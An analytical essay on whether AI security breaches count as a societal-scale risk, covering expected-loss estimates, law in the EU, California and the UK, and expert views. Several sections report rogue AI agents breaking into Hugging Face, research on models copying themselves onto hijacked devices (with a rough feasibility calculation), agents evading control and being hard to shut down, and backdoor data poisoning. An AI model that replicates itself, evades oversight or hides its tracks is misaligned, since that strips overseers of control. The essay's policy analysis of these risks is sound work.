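The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI has so far affected jobs much as earlier technologies did, but he doesn't think the same is true of its dangers. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he thinks some of AI's risks surprise even its developers. If he is right, we can infer little from past breaches about how bad the worst future breach will be.

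This argument would support almost any prediction of disaster, because even a long run of years without one wouldn't count against it. Security specialists have been predicting a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, discusses why that attack hasn't happened and whether swarms of hacking agents could change that. He thinks AI has favoured defenders so far.

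Governments prepare for disasters that have never happened to them. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) treats a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic. However, engineers understand how a power grid fails, and the government could learn from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI breach would spread through an economy, and no such disaster has happened in another country for governments to study.

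### An expected-loss calculation

Whether a rare disaster or ordinary AI breaches look like the bigger problem can depend on how likely the disaster is. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 AI breaches a year with an average cost of $6 million, close to IBM's averages for its costliest kinds of attack on AI. Together they cost $6 billion. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year of an AI breach that does $500 billion of damage. Its expected cost is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion a year, which is more than the ordinary breaches cost. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost is $5 billion, which is less.

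| Yearly chance of the $500 billion event | Expected cost per year | Compared with $6 billion from ordinary breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | much smaller |
| 1% | $5 billion | slightly smaller |
| 1.2% | $6 billion | equal |
| 2% | $10 billion | larger |
| 10% | $50 billion | much larger |

We can't determine from data which row is right. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that there are two sound ways to estimate a probability. A car insurer counts similar past events, and a poker player calculates from the known rules of the game. Neither method works for AI disasters, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

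Waiting for more data wouldn't help much either. If the true chance of a disaster were 2% a year, fifty years would pass without one about 36% of the time, compared with about 61% if it were 1%. Fifty quiet years would be only weak evidence for 1% over 2%. Ruling out 2% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150 quiet years, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

Even if we knew the chance of a disaster, comparing expected costs wouldn't tell us where to spend money. Suppose $1 billion spent on better access controls would prevent half of the ordinary losses, saving $3 billion a year. If spending the same amount on preventing the disaster only cut its chance from 2% to 1.8%, it would reduce expected losses by $1 billion. The access controls would be the better purchase, even though the disaster has the higher expected cost.

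Insurers can spread a thousand separate losses of $6 million, but a single loss of $500 billion could bankrupt them as well. A government might therefore reasonably pay more than the expected cost of such a disaster to avoid it.

### Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent prediction of a loss on this scale. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices under one controller. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI became more powerful.

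Amodei's warning is mainly about a vast break-in by AI agents, rather than attacks on AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), he had in mind a more capable version of the OpenAI swarm that broke into Hugging Face.

An AI security breach could still play a part. Someone might steal a model's weights and use them to launch the swarm, or the swarm might take over unprotected AI servers for their processors. But attackers don't have to steal a model if open-weight ones are good enough. Saxe discusses how states could train models such as Kimi into cyber weapons. Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president quoted in Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), is more worried about swarms that people deploy maliciously than about accidental ones like OpenAI's.

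Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, considers attacks on AI systems less important than attacks by people using AI or by AIs acting on their own. If he is right, Amodei's warning is a reason to worry about AI but not much of a reason to worry about AI security breaches. If only one in five of the $500 billion events in the expected-loss example began with an attack on an AI system, the chance of a disaster from an AI breach would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and its expected cost from $10 billion to $2 billion.

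Many computer scientists doubt the prediction itself. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet consists of many networks, with equipment from different makers running different software, so there is no central switch to take over. John Thickstun of Cornell said a swarm would need enormous computing power and would have trouble getting it without human help.

Anthropic tried to answer the second objection in October. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), the company found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves, though they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did replicate across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that the models could get computing power by combining many cheap internet-connected devices.

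A rough calculation shows why this would be awkward but perhaps not impossible. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes. If a hijacked television has 2 gigabytes to spare, eight of them can hold one copy. Each new token has to pass through all eight, and if every step takes a twentieth of a second, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes almost seven minutes. That is slow, but ten million televisions could run more than a million copies. (The calculation ignores the televisions' slow processors, which would make things worse for the swarm.)

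Ten million is a realistic size for a botnet. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes one that grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to over 10 million in 2025, and another that may have had tens of millions. Their operators used them for fraud, such as fake clicks on advertisements, and the internet kept working. There is precedent for very large botnets but not for control of the whole internet. The new danger would be a botnet that could improvise when defenders tried to remove it.

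Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that Anthropic's post was an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, was more open to the possibility, saying in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor a certainty. Her answer is probably the fairest, though it fits every row of the table above.

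A swarm could also fall far short of Amodei's prediction and still be a disaster. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worried more about an out-of-control AI causing an industrial accident than about the whole internet.

### Familiar weaknesses

Many security specialists think AI incidents need better ordinary security rather than a new label. Katie Barnett of the security firm Toro Solutions said in SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* that the July attack involved problems her profession deals with every day, including vulnerable software, excessive permissions and exposed credentials. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Both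 were talking about an agent break-in, but IBM's findings on the causes of attacks on AI support the same conclusion.

Knowing that an attacker used a familiar method helps in choosing a remedy, but it is a poor guide to the scale of the harm, which depends more on what the attacker can reach after getting in. Criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old account protected only by a password, and the result was a fuel shortage.

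AI could also make familiar weaknesses more dangerous. Barnett warned that an agent can work through them much faster than a person. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI neglected basic protections, but they deny that thirty-year-old methods will be enough to control more capable agents.

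### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan make the most detailed case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organizations need time to build products and reorganize their work. They don't apply this argument to attacks, since a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. They say the outcome in that case depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

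Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have been better at this than any unaided person for years, and anyone can download them. They could have helped criminals, but software makers ran them on their own products and fixed the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend what they call resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm from any source. For example, they propose paying people to look for flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies.

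Since the events of 2026, they have come to think that agents could plausibly give attackers the advantage, and they now want urgent action and clear legal liability for AI companies. But they also think the break-ins support their view that problems become visible early, because the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

People have learned from an early accident before. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread by mistake to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Silicon Prairies recounts how this experiment, which was not meant to cause harm, led people to prepare for malicious attacks. Within weeks, the US Department of Defense had funded the first national computer emergency response team.

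Early warnings only help with dangers that leave visible signs, though. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, but a competent spy who copied a model's weights might leave no trace that anyone noticed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

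AI can be a normal technology and still pose a societal-scale risk. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that for a short time teenagers could bring down the biggest shopping sites. Electricity is a normal technology too, and the British government still plans for a national power outage. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Thompson mostly about what governments should do.

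### What alarm can cost

Exaggerated warnings can send effort to the wrong place. The security company Recorded Future argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that inflated claims about such events can obscure how AI is changing the threats, and therefore what defenders should do first. The company has a commercial interest in what defenders buy, but the concern is reasonable. A hospital that spends its small security budget on protection against rogue AI swarms may have nothing left to replace its old passwords.

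Warnings with deadlines can also reduce public trust. Amodei's 12-month window ends in September 2027. If there is no botnet by then, people may take the next warning less seriously, even though he said only that a swarm could become capable of the attack. The evidence that people grow tired of ordinary breaches is mixed, but a failed prediction gives them a better reason to ignore warnings than another letter about stolen data.

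Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about how governments might respond to alarm. They call a measure extraordinary if it restricts something because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on open-weight models would do at least the first two, because it would take the models away from everyone in order to stop a few criminals.

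They cite American precedents from the 1990s. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The final law was much narrower, requiring the offender to have knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the export limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

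Fear of stolen or misused models could bring similar limits on AI, as well as more secrecy. If only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, only their own staff can study them closely, and outside researchers will find fewer flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban might also gain little time.

But alarm can lead to milder measures. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare if it is done well. They also credit AI safety campaigners with keeping pressure on companies. By early December 2026, the federal response to the break-ins had not included the restrictions they fear.

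### What the label changes in law

The definitions that lawmakers use for very large AI risks decide which breaches a developer has to prevent or report.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks, and report serious incidents.

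These duties begin before anything has gone wrong. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The code also lists four risks that developers must always assess, including "cyber offence", the use of a model to attack others. The Act will separately require makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to guard against data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

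According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

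SB 53 is weaker on model theft than it first appears. It requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer discovered a theft in March and a gang used the model to shut down a hospital in September, the developer might not have to report the theft until patients were harmed.

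| Event | EU rules for the most capable models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a leading model's weights, with no known harm | report under the code of practice | no report required |
| Someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people | report | report |
| A planted instruction makes a company's assistant leak customer files | probably no report under the AI Act, but data protection law may require one | no report required |
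| Hijacked agents do more than $1 billion of damage to property | report | report if the agents acted without meaningful human oversight |
| A rival distills a model through fake accounts | probably no report | no report required |

The fourth row shows that, oddly, an attack may not count as conduct without human oversight under the Californian definition if a criminal directs every step the hijacked agents take. The developer could still have to report the attack if the agents had evaded their users' control. SB 53 also applies only to models near the frontier. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require another law.

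The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a guide for people who prepare for emergencies. It scores each risk by likelihood and impact, and it puts no duties on AI companies. The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including several kinds of cyber attack, according to Defence Online (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one scenario in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and destroys software. Restoring the service could take months, and people could die.

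AI itself is on a separate list, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 slower-moving problems. Dependence on a few global technology companies has its own entry. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and kept the register under review.

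With a list organized by damaged services, planners can store bottled water without first deciding whether AI breaches are a societal-scale risk, because the emergency plan for a poisoned or interrupted water supply is much the same whether the attacker used a stolen password, a hijacked agent or a swarm. But such a list gives AI developers no reason to protect their weights, whereas the European rules do.

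### Which kinds of breach would qualify?

A middle position would reserve the societal-scale label for the few kinds of AI breach that could plausibly harm essential services, public safety or a large part of the population. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this position when they recommend defending against specific risks instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe.

| Kind of breach | Does it qualify? | What would have to be true |
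|---|---|---|
| Hijack of one company's office assistant | no | |
| Theft of access to a model | no | |
| Distillation | rarely | the copy gives attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere |
| One planted instruction that works on many agents | yes, in some cases | the agents can move money or change systems, and the attack outruns the repair |
| Malicious update to a popular agent | yes, in some cases | it reaches a very large number of users before anyone notices |
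| Hijack of an agent that runs an essential service | yes, in some cases | staff can't quickly take over by hand |
| Theft of a leading model's weights | yes, in some cases | the thief can do serious harm before defenders catch up |
| Theft of a chatbot provider's conversations | yes, in some cases | it exposes private details of a large part of the population |
| Poisoning of a leading model's training data | unproven | the sabotage survives later training and triggers in many products |

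Stolen conversations are hard to classify. A theft of all of ChatGPT's records could easily affect a large part of many countries' populations, as the Equifax breach did in the US. But if every breach of that size is a societal-scale risk, the label covers something that has already happened several times without a lasting crisis. The label would be more useful if it required harm that people can't ignore, such as widespread blackmail using the stolen conversations.

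Model theft qualifies as a societal-scale risk mainly when the stolen model is unreleased and has much stronger hacking or biological abilities than freely available models. The theft of research findings that would let a state break widely used encryption could also qualify.

Data poisoning is harder to classify, because nobody has shown that an attacker can poison a leading model with serious results. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted was harmless. Leaving poisoning off the list could be a mistake if a later experiment plants something worse in a larger model, but adding it now would apply the label to an attack that may not work.

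The same kind of breach can also be trivial or disastrous depending on what the attacker does next, so it makes more sense to apply the label to a system before anyone attacks it. A regulator could ask how many people depend on an agent, what it can do without approval, and how quickly its maker can shut it off. An agent that controls the pumps for a single city might deserve much stricter rules than one that only drafts emails, which would need little more than ordinary security even with millions of users.
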